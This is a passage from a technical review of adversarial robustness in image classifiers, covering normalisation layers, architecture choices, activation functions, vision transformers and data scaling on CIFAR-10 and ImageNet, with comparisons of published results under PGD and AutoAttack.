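Awais and colleagues blamed the vulnerability on batch normalisation's stored averages, which no longer fit once an attack has shifted the network's features. They claim in their abstract that the vulnerability "disappears" when the layer uses the attacked batch's own statistics instead, but they measured only a partial recovery. On ImageNet, at a budget of about 2/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 4.4% to 19.0%. The gain was larger on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

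Even the partial recovery may overstate the benefit. If the attack was computed using the network's stored averages and the network then used different ones, the attack was aimed at the wrong network. In a related test with AutoAttack, Walter and colleagues updated the averages of an ordinarily trained ResNet-20 by passing adversarial examples through it, without changing any other weights. Robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed below 1%, and it did not improve at smaller budgets either.

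Some other kinds of normalisation store no averages, so they provide another test of whether outdated averages are the main cause of fragility. Instance normalisation computes a mean and variance for each channel of each image. Layer normalisation computes them over all the channels of one image, and group normalisation over a group of channels. If outdated averages were the main cause, networks with these layers should be about as robust as networks without normalisation. Benz and colleagues changed only the normalisation and trained on clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD with an l2 budget of 0.25.

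| Network | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% / 34.0% | 93.7% / 28.6% | 90.7% / 13.4% | 92.5% / 28.9% | 92.8% / 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% / 29.2% | 95.6% / 9.2% | 93.4% / 10.8% | 90.4% / 7.2% | 92.6% / 6.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.5% / 30.4% | 70.5% / 16.8% | 63.1% / 14.3% | 68.4% / 19.7% | 69.0% / 19.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.6% / 28.0% | 76.5% / 19.5% | 68.0% / 13.7% | 71.1% / 17.4% | 74.7% / 20.3% |

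All four kinds of normalisation made the networks more fragile. Replacing batch normalisation with layer or group normalisation changed accuracy under attack by at most 3 points in either direction, except on SVHN, where it recovered 5 to 7 points. Outdated stored averages may contribute to the fragility of batch normalisation, but they can't explain why normalisation layers that store no averages are about as fragile.

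Awais and colleagues had instead taken their comparison as support for their explanation, because layer normalisation reached 30.1% accuracy under PGD, against 23.8% for batch normalisation. But the ranking depended on the attack. A ResNet-20 without normalisation, trained from starting weights chosen by a method called Fixup, did best under PGD. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the differences between class scores, it reached only 17.9%, against 23.7% for batch normalisation.

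### RobustNorm and better estimates of the statistics

RobustNorm is the replacement layer that Awais and colleagues proposed. It divides by a power of the range instead of the standard deviation:

$$y=\frac{z-\mu}{r^{\,p}}$$

Here r is the feature's range in the batch (its largest value minus its smallest), and p is a setting they fixed at 0.2. They expected the range to suppress extreme feature values, which earlier work had linked to attacks. One version takes the mean μ from stored averages, so that the layer also works on small test batches.

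In reported results, replacing batch normalisation with RobustNorm raised a ResNet-38's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 20.8% to 72.3%. It also raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 4.4% to 20.5%, while reducing clean accuracy by only 1.3 points.

These figures suggest gradient masking. The ResNet-38 that kept 72.3% accuracy under PGD kept only 29.2% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. The two attacks limit the size of the alteration differently, so the 43-point gap isn't proof of masking, but it needs an explanation. Awais and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack. *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization*, a later paper on the method, describes RobustNorm as "first steps towards a solution". Choosing the layer for its robustness would be premature until it has held up against AutoAttack and an attack designed for it.

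*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization (2025)* keeps batch normalisation and uses shrinkage to try to estimate its mean and variance more accurately. Shrinkage pulls many noisy estimates towards a common value, which can lower their total error even though it biases each one. The paper proves that the shrunken estimates remain more accurate when an attacker adds bounded perturbations, and reports more stable statistics and better accuracy under attack. However, the proof concerns only the error of the estimates, and an attacker who knows the network can still search for alterations that fool it.

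### Features that normalisation makes easier to learn

Benz and colleagues argue that batch normalisation both raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness because it makes non-robust features much easier to learn. A feature is useful if it helps to predict the label, and robust if it still helps after the worst permitted alteration to the image. Ordinary training encourages the network to use every useful feature, including non-robust ones that a tiny alteration can reverse.

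They tested this on altered training sets. In one set, only non-robust features predicted the label. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation never rose above chance accuracy (10%), while the same network with batch normalisation began to learn after about 25 epochs. In another set, robust and non-robust features pointed to different classes, so the network's answers on test images showed which kind it had learned. With batch normalisation, the network first followed the robust features, with about 80% accuracy by that measure, and later switched to the non-robust ones. Without it, the network followed the robust features throughout.

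They also measured how much the loss gradient changes direction near an image:

$$\mathrm{LIGS}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(x+\nu)}{\lVert\nabla L(x)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(x+\nu)\rVert}\right]$$

Here ν is random noise, and LIGS stands for local input gradient similarity. A value of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction. In ordinary training, LIGS fell over time and was always lower with batch normalisation.

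Easier training is not enough to explain why normalised networks shift towards non-robust features. Benz and colleagues compared a residual network trained with Fixup to one with batch normalisation. The Fixup network reached almost the same clean accuracy, but its LIGS stayed higher, so the shift does not come only from normalised networks being further along in their training. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why normalisation favours non-robust features.

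The account also implies that batch normalisation should do little harm to robustness in adversarial training, because non-robust features no longer lower the loss when a network trains on attacked images.

### How sensitivity can grow with depth

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, offer a mathematical reason for the fragility. They study the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in its input:

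$$\mathrm{Lip}(F)=\sup_{X\neq Y}\frac{\lVert F(X)-F(Y)\rVert}{\lVert X-Y\rVert}$$

If this constant is small and the class scores lie far apart, no small alteration can change the label. Soleymani and colleagues proved that for a network with m normalised layers, some choice of weights gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F)\ \ge\ C\,e^{\gamma m}$$

where C and γ are positive numbers that don't depend on m. The weights in the proof are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the features without lengthening them. The main proof also leaves out activation functions, so only the normalisation can cause the growth.

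Their version of the layer works on a matrix with one row for each image in the batch and one column for each feature. It divides every column by its length. (They leave out the subtraction of the mean for convenience and show that the result survives with it.)

The growth comes from a difference in rank, the number of independent rows in the matrix. In an example with two images and two features, batch Y has one image with features (1, 1) and another with (0, 0), so its rank is one. Batch X is the same except that its second image has features (δ, −δ), where δ is tiny, which raises the rank to two. Each layer in this example rotates each image's pair of features by 30 degrees and then normalises the columns.

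The rotation turns the first image's features into about 1.37 and 0.37. Normalisation brings both back to about 1 by multiplying one feature by 0.73 and the other by 2.73, and it must apply the same factors to the second image. In batch X, the gap between the second image's two features grows from 2δ to 4δ, then doubles at every later layer until it is no longer small. Twenty layers can enlarge it about a million times. In batch Y, the second image stays at (0, 0) however deep the network is. The network therefore produces very different outputs for two batches that were almost identical.

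Soleymani and colleagues also showed that if a linear classifier follows their network, an exponentially small alteration can change a label that the classifier predicted by a clear margin.

They then looked for the same effect in a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. An image's pixel values also form a matrix, and most of the energy in CIFAR-10 images lies in the first few of 32 components. One kind of noise changed only the strengths of existing components, while three others added random values to pixels, rows or columns. At equal noise energy, the noise that introduced new components lowered accuracy much more.

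### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes a layer that normalises with the current batch's own statistics. Deployed networks and proper AutoAttack tests use evaluation mode, where the stored mean and standard deviation make the layer a fixed linear rescaling:

$$y=\frac{a}{\sigma}\,z+\Big(b-\frac{a\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

An attacker who alters an image can't change σ, so the batch's scaling no longer adjusts in response to the alteration. A fixed rescaling can still amplify a small change. In the example above, stored multipliers of 0.73 and 2.73 would also double the gap at each layer. But the cause could be found by looking for large values of a/σ in a single layer. The theorem is surprising because the growth can't be detected from limits on the weight matrices alone, and that difficulty is much smaller once the multipliers are fixed.

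The thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes limits on how much each convolutional layer can amplify its input. As these limits tightened, the batch normalisation layers compensated by amplifying more. Removing those layers made the networks more robust but noticeably lowered test accuracy and made training harder.

A worst case is also far from typical. When Soleymani and colleagues chose weights to maximise the effect, sensitivity grew exponentially with depth for the special pairs of inputs in their construction, but hardly changed for random nearby pairs. Galloway and colleagues' results show no such exponential growth in trained networks. Batch normalisation lowered the accuracy of VGG networks under PGD by 15 percentage points at 8 layers, 10 at 11 layers and 12 at 13 layers. Accuracy with batch normalisation was about the same at 13, 16 and 19 layers, between 28%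 and 30%.

The noise experiment is less closely connected to the theorem than it seems. The proof concerns the rank of a whole batch, with one row per image, whereas the experiment changes the rank of a single photograph. The experiment also mainly compares kinds of noise within a normalised network, and any classifier might cope better with changes to an image's existing patterns than with fine grain. Galloway and colleagues provide more direct evidence about noise. Across five strengths of Gaussian noise, a 13-layer VGG network averaged 64.5% accuracy without batch normalisation and 43.6% with it.

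The theorem therefore shows that normalisation can make a network extremely sensitive, but not that it does so in the networks people use. It also doesn't show what adversarial training can achieve, because the proof chooses weights that make the network sensitive, while adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce that sensitivity.

### Adversarial training without normalisation

Benz and colleagues tested their prediction by training a ResNet-18 only on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Batch normalisation did not affect its robust accuracy or its LIGS, which stayed near 1 throughout. They report the same pattern for layer, instance and group normalisation, and on ImageNet. Their attacks were weaker than AutoAttack, so they could have missed a small difference, but this is still the most direct test of whether batch normalisation holds adversarial training back.

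The evidence on the other side comes mainly from Wang and colleagues, whose method, NoFrost, trains a ResNet without any normalisation layers. It keeps the features on a steady scale by standardising the weights instead:

$$\hat{W}_{ij}=\gamma\,\frac{W_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{N}}$$

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the weights in row i, N is the number of weights in the row, and γ is a fixed number. None of these values depends on the images, so clean and attacked images pass through the same calculation. Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to clean and attacked ImageNet images in training, with a budget of 8/255.

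| Network | Loss | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Both APGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | Average of clean and attacked | Batch | 52.7% | 10.6% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-26 | Average of clean and attacked | None (NoFrost) | 70.1% | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Average of clean and attacked | Batch | 59.3% | 13.6% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | Batch | 49.3% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
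| ResNet-50 | Average of clean and attacked | None (NoFrost) | 74.1% | 22.5% | 9.4% |

Clean accuracy is 15 to 17 points higher than with the same loss and batch normalisation. The gain in robustness is much smaller under the stronger attacks than under PGD, at 3.1 points for the ResNet-50 and 1.3 for the ResNet-26. Wang and colleagues label the stronger attacks AutoAttack, but they ran a fast version with only the two APGD attacks, so the full test might lower the figures further. Their abstract also gives a higher PGD figure for the ResNet-50 than the table does, 23.56%.

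PGD also seems unreliable for this comparison. PGD with momentum was more effective than plain PGD against the ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, leaving 10.3% accuracy, but far less effective against the network without normalisation, leaving 36.1%.

It's also unclear whether the gains came from removing the batch statistics. Instance normalisation doesn't mix statistics across images, so it should have produced most of the gains if mixing were the main obstacle. In a ResNet-26, it raised clean accuracy by only 4.1 points, compared with 17.5 for NoFrost, and accuracy under PGD by 0.5 points. Something else in the normaliser-free design probably accounts for much of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also doubted that batch statistics were the main problem.

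The results at 8/255 mostly show that NoFrost is a better way to train on a mix of clean and attacked images. Wang and colleagues also compared it with two low-compute methods that train on attacked images alone, at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255. NoFrost had 36.1% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 31.9% for the better of the two alternatives. Rebuffi and colleagues reached over 34% at this budget with a ResNet-50 that had batch normalisation and a separate scale and offset for attacked images. The studies used different settings, but removing batch normalisation may gain only a percentage point or two over a well-trained network of this kind.

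### Training only the normalisation layers

Walter and colleagues trained only the batch normalisation scales and offsets of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which make up 0.15% of its weights, and froze everything else. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

| What adversarial training changed | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 95.9% | 0.2% |
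| Stored averages | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| Scales and offsets | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Stored averages, scales and offsets | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| All weights, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| Normalisation layers only, with random weights elsewhere | 56.7% | 2.0% |

Retraining the normalisation layers gave the ordinary network about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training. Walter and colleagues divided each layer's scale a by its standard deviation σ and found that the average of this multiplier, a/σ, had fallen in most layers. They concluded that the network gains robustness by turning off some fragile features. When the other weights were random, there were no useful features to select, and the network had almost no robustness.

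The experiment shows that these few weights have a lot of influence, but not that they limit adversarial training. With full training, robust and clean accuracy were both still 12 points higher, so the normalisation layers can't replace features that the rest of the network has to learn.

*Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs (2023)* describes a similar influence in ordinary training. Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the weights before each update, much as adversarial weight perturbation does, and makes networks somewhat robust to very small changes to the image. Perturbing only the normalisation layers' weights was enough to get this benefit under both APGD attacks. One of the networks was a vision transformer, which normally uses layer normalisation, so the influence isn't limited to batch normalisation.

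In a 2025 workshop paper, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar studied the question within adversarial training. They used partial adversarial training, which applies the method to some layers and trains the others differently. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) had used the idea to compare layers by depth and found that the early ones contribute most to robustness. Zeise and Vlaar varied how they optimised the batch normalisation layers and examined how this interacts with other design choices. In a summary of the work, Vlaar (2025) explains the motivation for studying these layers, which is that they typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's weights, yet training them alone can produce a working classifier. Their outsized effect is a reason to tune them carefully, but it isn't evidence that a network would be more robust without them, because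 an influential layer can either help or harm robustness.

### What the leading networks use

The best networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking are WideResNets, which normally have a batch normalisation layer before each convolution. Unless their developers changed that design, the highest independently confirmed robust accuracy, 73.7%, was achieved with batch normalisation. Removing it might still improve the result somewhat, but batch normalisation is very unlikely to keep robust accuracy low. The transformer with the slightly higher self-reported score differs in too many other ways to show the effect of its layer normalisation.

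A controlled test would train four versions of the same large network on attacked images only, using batch, layer, group or no normalisation. It would tune the learning rate separately for each version and run the full AutoAttack on the best checkpoints. The comparison by Benz and colleagues comes closest, but it used a small network and weaker attacks.

### When a replacement is worth trying

A developer who trains a convolutional network on attacked images only, or with TRADES, has little reason to remove batch normalisation. The best available comparison showed no gain, and training is harder without it. Awais and colleagues had to cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 before their networks would train without normalisation. Galloway and colleagues couldn't train a VGG network deeper than 13 layers without it, and one of their attempts at 13 layers failed. Correcting the weight decay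 or the mode used for generating attacks takes less effort and is better supported by evidence.

A normaliser-free network is more attractive if training must include clean images and clean accuracy matters most. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that it improves clean accuracy a lot and robustness a little. A network designed to train without normalisation, such as one with standardised weights or Fixup, is a better choice than an existing network with the layers deleted, since deleting them often ruins training. A network with batch normalisation and a TRADES-style penalty is also worth including in the comparison.

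Layer or group normalisation makes sense when memory limits allow only a few images per batch, because batch statistics are then too noisy. Neither has a demonstrated advantage in robust accuracy when everything else stays the same. Rebuffi and colleagues found that these layers can fail as badly as batch normalisation on mixed batches, so changing the normalisation layer requires the same AutoAttack check as any other change to the network.

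## Depth, width, activation functions and transformers

The rest of a network's design seems to affect robust accuracy more than its normalisation layers do. On ImageNet, better designs for convolutional networks have added 4 to 9 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the gain has been about 3 points with basic training and 1 point or less with the strongest training methods.

### Why robustness takes a larger network

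A robust classifier has to correctly label each training image and every permitted alteration of it. This can require a more complicated boundary between the classes than labeling the original images alone.

Suppose images had just two colour values, x and y. Two images of class A lie at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and one image of class B lies at (3, 1). The straight line y = x − 1 separates the classes. If an attacker can change each value by up to 1, the classifier must correctly classify every point in a square around each image. The three squares don't overlap, but no straight line separates the A squares from the B square, because any line with both A squares on one side also has everything between them on that side, including part of the B square. A boundary with a corner can separate them, by assigning an image to B if x is above 1.5 and y is below 2.5. This takes two linear tests instead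 of one, and a real image has thousands of colour values.

Xie and Yuille looked for this effect on ImageNet by adding layers to their ResNet-152. In ordinary training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. In adversarial training, it raised accuracy under 2,000-step targeted PGD by 2.4 points, and still deeper networks did better again:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
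|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

(The paper's text gives the deepest network 68.7% clean accuracy.)

Clean accuracy and robustness rose together, which suggests that the smaller networks were too small for the task. But the extra layers also added parameters and compute, so the experiment shows that a larger network helps, not that depth in particular does. Some of the gains were also small. The step to 200 layers added 1.6 points, compared with 1.1 from halving the batch size on the ResNet-152.

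### Depth and width at equal compute

To test the effect of depth alone, researchers have to make deeper networks narrower so that compute stays the same. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 residual networks to study such design choices. Their networks process an image in three stages of decreasing resolution, and the most robust ones had fewer blocks and less width in the last stage.

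They then varied the balance between depth and width at fixed compute. Robustness peaked when blocks made up about 70% of the sum of blocks and widening factors, and it fell quickly beyond that. A WideResNet-70-16 has 33 blocks and widening factors that add up to 48, so blocks make up 41% of the sum. Their largest design has 68 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, which brings blocks to 69%.

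Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet. They described a network's shape by its width-depth ratio:

$$\mathrm{WD}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

Here n is the number of stages, and W_i and D_i are the numbers of channels and blocks in stage i. The formula leaves out the last stage. A ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, while the most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. A WideResNet-70-16 has a ratio of about 35, and a WideResNet reshaped by the 70% rule has a ratio of about 11. Two groups using different datasets and measures found much the same shape, which makes the finding fairly credible. But deep, narrow networks often run more slowly than expected from their operation count, because layers have to run one after another.

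### Block design, and how the gains shrink

Huang and colleagues also redesigned the block, the small group of layers that a residual network repeats. Their version reduces the number of channels, applies a chain of small convolutions, each feeding the next, and then restores the channels. In a network the size of WideResNet-70-16, the new block raised accuracy under a 40-step Carlini–Wagner attack from 54.5% to 57.8%. The chain of convolutions contributed the most to this gain, 1.4 points.

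The two groups disagree about squeeze-and-excitation, a component that rescales each channel according to the whole image. Huang and colleagues found that the standard version lowered robustness on CIFAR-10 by about half a point, unless they added a shortcut around it. Peng and colleagues found a 2-point gain on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues attributed the difference to the reduction ratio, which sets how far the component compresses its channel information. The CIFAR-10 test had used a ratio of 16, and they used 4. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their own WideResNet tests the component lowered robustness only at ratios above 32, and the version with the shortcut worked as well at 64 as at 16.

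RobustResNet combines the new block with the new shape. The next table compares it with WideResNets under the same TRADES training on CIFAR-10. Results are averaged over three runs, and compute is in billions of operations per image.

| Compute | WideResNet: parameters | WideResNet: AutoAttack | RobustResNet: parameters | RobustResNet: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 36.5 million | 51.7% | 19.2 million | 54.4% |
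| About 10 | 66.5 million | 52.0% | 39.0 million | 55.5% |
| About 19 | 128 million | 52.6% | 75.9 million | 55.8% |
| About 39 | 267 million | 52.8% | 147 million | 56.3% |

The smallest RobustResNet beats the largest WideResNet with about an eighth of the compute. Under this training, making the WideResNet seven times larger added only 1.1 points, while changing the design added 2.8 to 3.5.

The advantage is smaller with better training. With a stronger training method but no extra images, the 147-million-parameter RobustResNet reached 61.10%. The best earlier result without extra images was 60.07%, from a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters. Another team published that score, so differences in training may account for some of the 1-point gap.

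The design by Peng and colleagues gained even less with the best training data. Their modified WideResNet-70-16 reached 71.07%, against 70.69% for the standard one, when both trained on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, a difference of 38 test images. This gap between two single runs could be partly chance, because in repeated runs by Huang and colleagues, the AutoAttack scores of a single WideResNet design had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points.

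More and better data has raised robust accuracy much more than changes in architecture have. The standard WideResNet-70-16 scored 64.20% in 2021 with one million generated images and 6.5 points more in 2023 with 50 million, though longer training also contributed to that gain.

### Why smooth activation functions help

Most convolutional networks use the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. This is awkward for a gradient-based attack. If a unit's input is −0.01, the slope is zero, so the gradient contains no sign that a tiny change to the image would switch the unit on. A smooth approximation called parametric softplus avoids the jump:

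$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

When α is 10, the slope is 0.475 at −0.01 and 0.525 at +0.01, so nearly active units also contribute to the gradient the attack uses.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, separated the activation function's effect on the attack from its effect on the weight updates. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack at 4/255. In the first four rows below, the network computes its output with ReLU, and only the slope used for the gradients changes. The last row uses SiLU, a smooth function equal to x times the sigmoid of x, for both the output and the gradients.

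| Where training uses a smooth function | Clean accuracy | 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both kinds of gradient | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| The whole network (SiLU) | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Using better gradients for the attack added 1.5 points, and using them for the weight updates added 2.8, so the stronger training attack explains the smaller part of the benefit. A second attack step with ReLU added 0.6 points.

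Xie and colleagues did not use AutoAttack for this comparison, but gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the gain, since a smooth network should also give the test attack better gradients. The size of the gain is less certain. When Peng and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy under ten-step PGD at the same budget rose by only 3.5 points, from 30.6% to 34.1%.

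On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that smooth activation functions usually did no better than ReLU under basic training, but SiLU did help under their stronger training method. They also found that smooth functions work well only if weight decay excludes the batch normalisation scales and offsets. A developer who changes only the activation function may therefore see no improvement.

### A3 and the rescaling of activations

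Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, kept the usual activation functions and rescaled the features near the end of the network. Their module, A3, uses a small learned layer to mark some channels for each image. It then computes

$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

where s₁ is the total size of all the features and s₂ is the total for the marked channels. The module multiplies the marked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the total is 1,000 and the marked channels hold half of it, f is about 0.9, so A3 cuts the marked channels to 10% and leaves the others at 90%. During training it also produces an opposite version that amplifies the features, and two extra loss terms reward the network for doing better with the attenuated version.

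For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, A3 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the module switched off:

| Network | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 85.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.1% | 51.6% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
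| Trained with A3, module on | 84.4% | 58.7% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

Most of the AutoAttack gain comes from the training, since it remains when the module is off. Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.7 under Carlini–Wagner and 0.6 under AutoAttack. This is probably because the module makes the cross-entropy gradient less useful to PGD, which is a mild form of gradient masking.

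Gonçalves and colleagues checked for masking. Accuracy fell with more attack steps and larger budgets, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. But they report no adaptive attack on A3. An obvious one would compute adversarial examples with the module off, or with its scaling factors held constant, then test them with the module on. Until someone tries this, the last 0.6 points are doubtful.

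The baseline was also weak. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, which had no such module, reached higher accuracy under AutoAttack (48.5%) than the network with A3, although its clean accuracy was about 2 points lower.

### The first layers of an ImageNet network

ImageNet photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10 images, so most networks shrink them in their first layers, called the stem. A ResNet-50 uses overlapping filters and then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Transformers instead cut the image into non-overlapping patches, a method since adopted in some newer convolutional networks, such as ConvNeXt.

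Peng and colleagues compared stems in a ResNet-50, with the same one-step training throughout and ten-step PGD at 4/255 as the test.

| Stem | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| Separate patches of 4 by 4 pixels | 55.4% | 31.7% |
| Patches of 4 by 4, starting every 2 pixels | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| Patches of 4 by 4, starting every pixel | 56.7% | 33.2% |
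| Overlapping filters, with part of the shrinking moved to a later layer | 57.1% | 33.1% |

Robustness improved steadily as the patches overlapped more. Widening the standard stem from 64 to 96 channels also gained 1.5 points, with only about 10,000 extra parameters.

These changes were tested individually with a fairly weak attack, but Peng and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the combined design. Under AutoAttack, the design raised the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 39.8% to 46.3% and that of a wider version from 42.0% to 48.9%. The gains are several times larger than on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because CIFAR-10 networks don't shrink the image in their stem, which leaves less to improve there. The experiments covered only convolutional networks, so they don't show how much a transformer would gain from an overlapping stem.

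### Transformers on CIFAR

Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks and usually need more training data. To provide this data, Wu and colleagues used 50 million images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They divided each CIFAR image into 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels and trained the transformers with ten-step TRADES and heavy label smoothing, which moves part of each label's probability to the other classes.

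These results depended on the generated images. After 1,000 epochs on the real CIFAR-10 images alone, the smaller transformer had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When generated images made up 90% of the training data, clean accuracy was 94.4% and accuracy under PGD was 73.8%. Robust overfitting probably caused some of the 17-point difference in robustness, because Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping.

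All the networks in the next table trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Transformer ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Transformer ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| Transformer ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
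| Transformer ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

After the same number of epochs, the smaller transformer is 0.6 points ahead of the WideResNet and uses just over half the compute per image. The larger one is 1.5 points ahead. Training five times as long adds another 2.8 points, so most of the headline lead over this WideResNet comes from longer training.

The training settings also differed. Wu and colleagues used a TRADES weight of 3, while the WideResNet was trained with 5. With a weight of 5, the smaller transformer's lead falls to 0.3 points. Wu and colleagues also replaced the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with a newer one called Lion, because the transformer trained poorly without it. Lion raised the score of a WideResNet-28-10 by only 0.1 points, so it doesn't explain the lead.

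The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues is a better match for the longest run because it also trained for 10,000 epochs. It is a larger WideResNet and used more and better generated images, so the transformer's 1.3-point lead over it is the best sign of a real advantage on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100, the smaller transformer and the WideResNet-70-16 had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, at 42.74% and 42.67%. The transformer's clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

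Wu and colleagues point out that transformer-based models lead the ImageNet ranking on RobustBench. The ranking doesn't hold model size or training constant, so it can't show on its own how much of that lead comes from the architecture.

### Which comparisons are fair

Of the comparisons below, only the RobustResNet result with basic training holds data and compute fixed, uses AutoAttack and averages several runs.

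| Change | Gain in points | Same data? | Same compute? | AutoAttack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 to ResNet-638 (Xie and Yuille) | 4.5 | Yes | No, four times the layers | No |
| WideResNet to RobustResNet, basic training (Huang and colleagues) | 3.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, best training without extra images | 1.0 | Yes | Not established | Yes |
| WideResNet to modified WideResNet (Peng and colleagues) | 0.4 | Yes | Same size and epochs | Yes |
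| ReLU to SiLU on ImageNet (Xie and colleagues) | 9.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding A3 (Gonçalves and colleagues) | 3.0 | Yes | Nearly | Yes, but no adaptive attack |
| WideResNet to ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs (Wu and colleagues) | 0.6 | Yes | Less for the transformer | Yes |
| WideResNet to ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | 4.3 | Yes | No, five times the epochs | Yes |

### What to change first

A developer working on CIFAR-10 without extra images should add generated ones before redesigning the network. After that, the activation function is the easiest part to change. The developer should replace ReLU with SiLU, exclude the batch normalisation scales and offsets from weight decay, try two or three weight decay values, and keep SiLU only if it gives higher robust accuracy than ReLU under AutoAttack.

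On ImageNet, the next thing to change is the stem, because overlapping filters and a few more channels add very little compute. The third step is to reshape the network at the same compute, with more blocks, fewer channels and a smaller last stage. A new block design comes after that because it takes more work. Enlarging the network comes later still, since a badly shaped network gains little from extra size.

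Switching to a transformer requires retuning the optimiser, the TRADES weight and the label smoothing together. The switch makes sense for a developer who has tens of millions of generated images and can train for thousands of epochs. With only the original CIFAR images, a convolutional network is the safer choice. Add-on modules such as A3 are best added last, after the baseline is well tuned and an adaptive attack is ready.

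## How far more data, larger models and more compute go

The further gains in robust accuracy from generated training images and larger networks depend on how much data and how large a network robust classification needs, and on how quickly the gains shrink. Theorists have proved lower limits on the data and network size needed for simplified problems. Two groups have fitted curves to hundreds of CIFAR-10 training runs to estimate what more compute would achieve.

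### Why robust learning can need more examples

In 2018, a wide residual network could classify nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the attacked test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether the training set was simply too small. They answered the question exactly for an artificial problem with two classes. Each example x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1:

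$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z$$

Here θ is the average of the positive class. Its length is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise z is Gaussian, and σ is a small constant times d^{1/4}. When d is large, the noise in each entry is much larger than the signal, so identifying the class requires summing over many entries.

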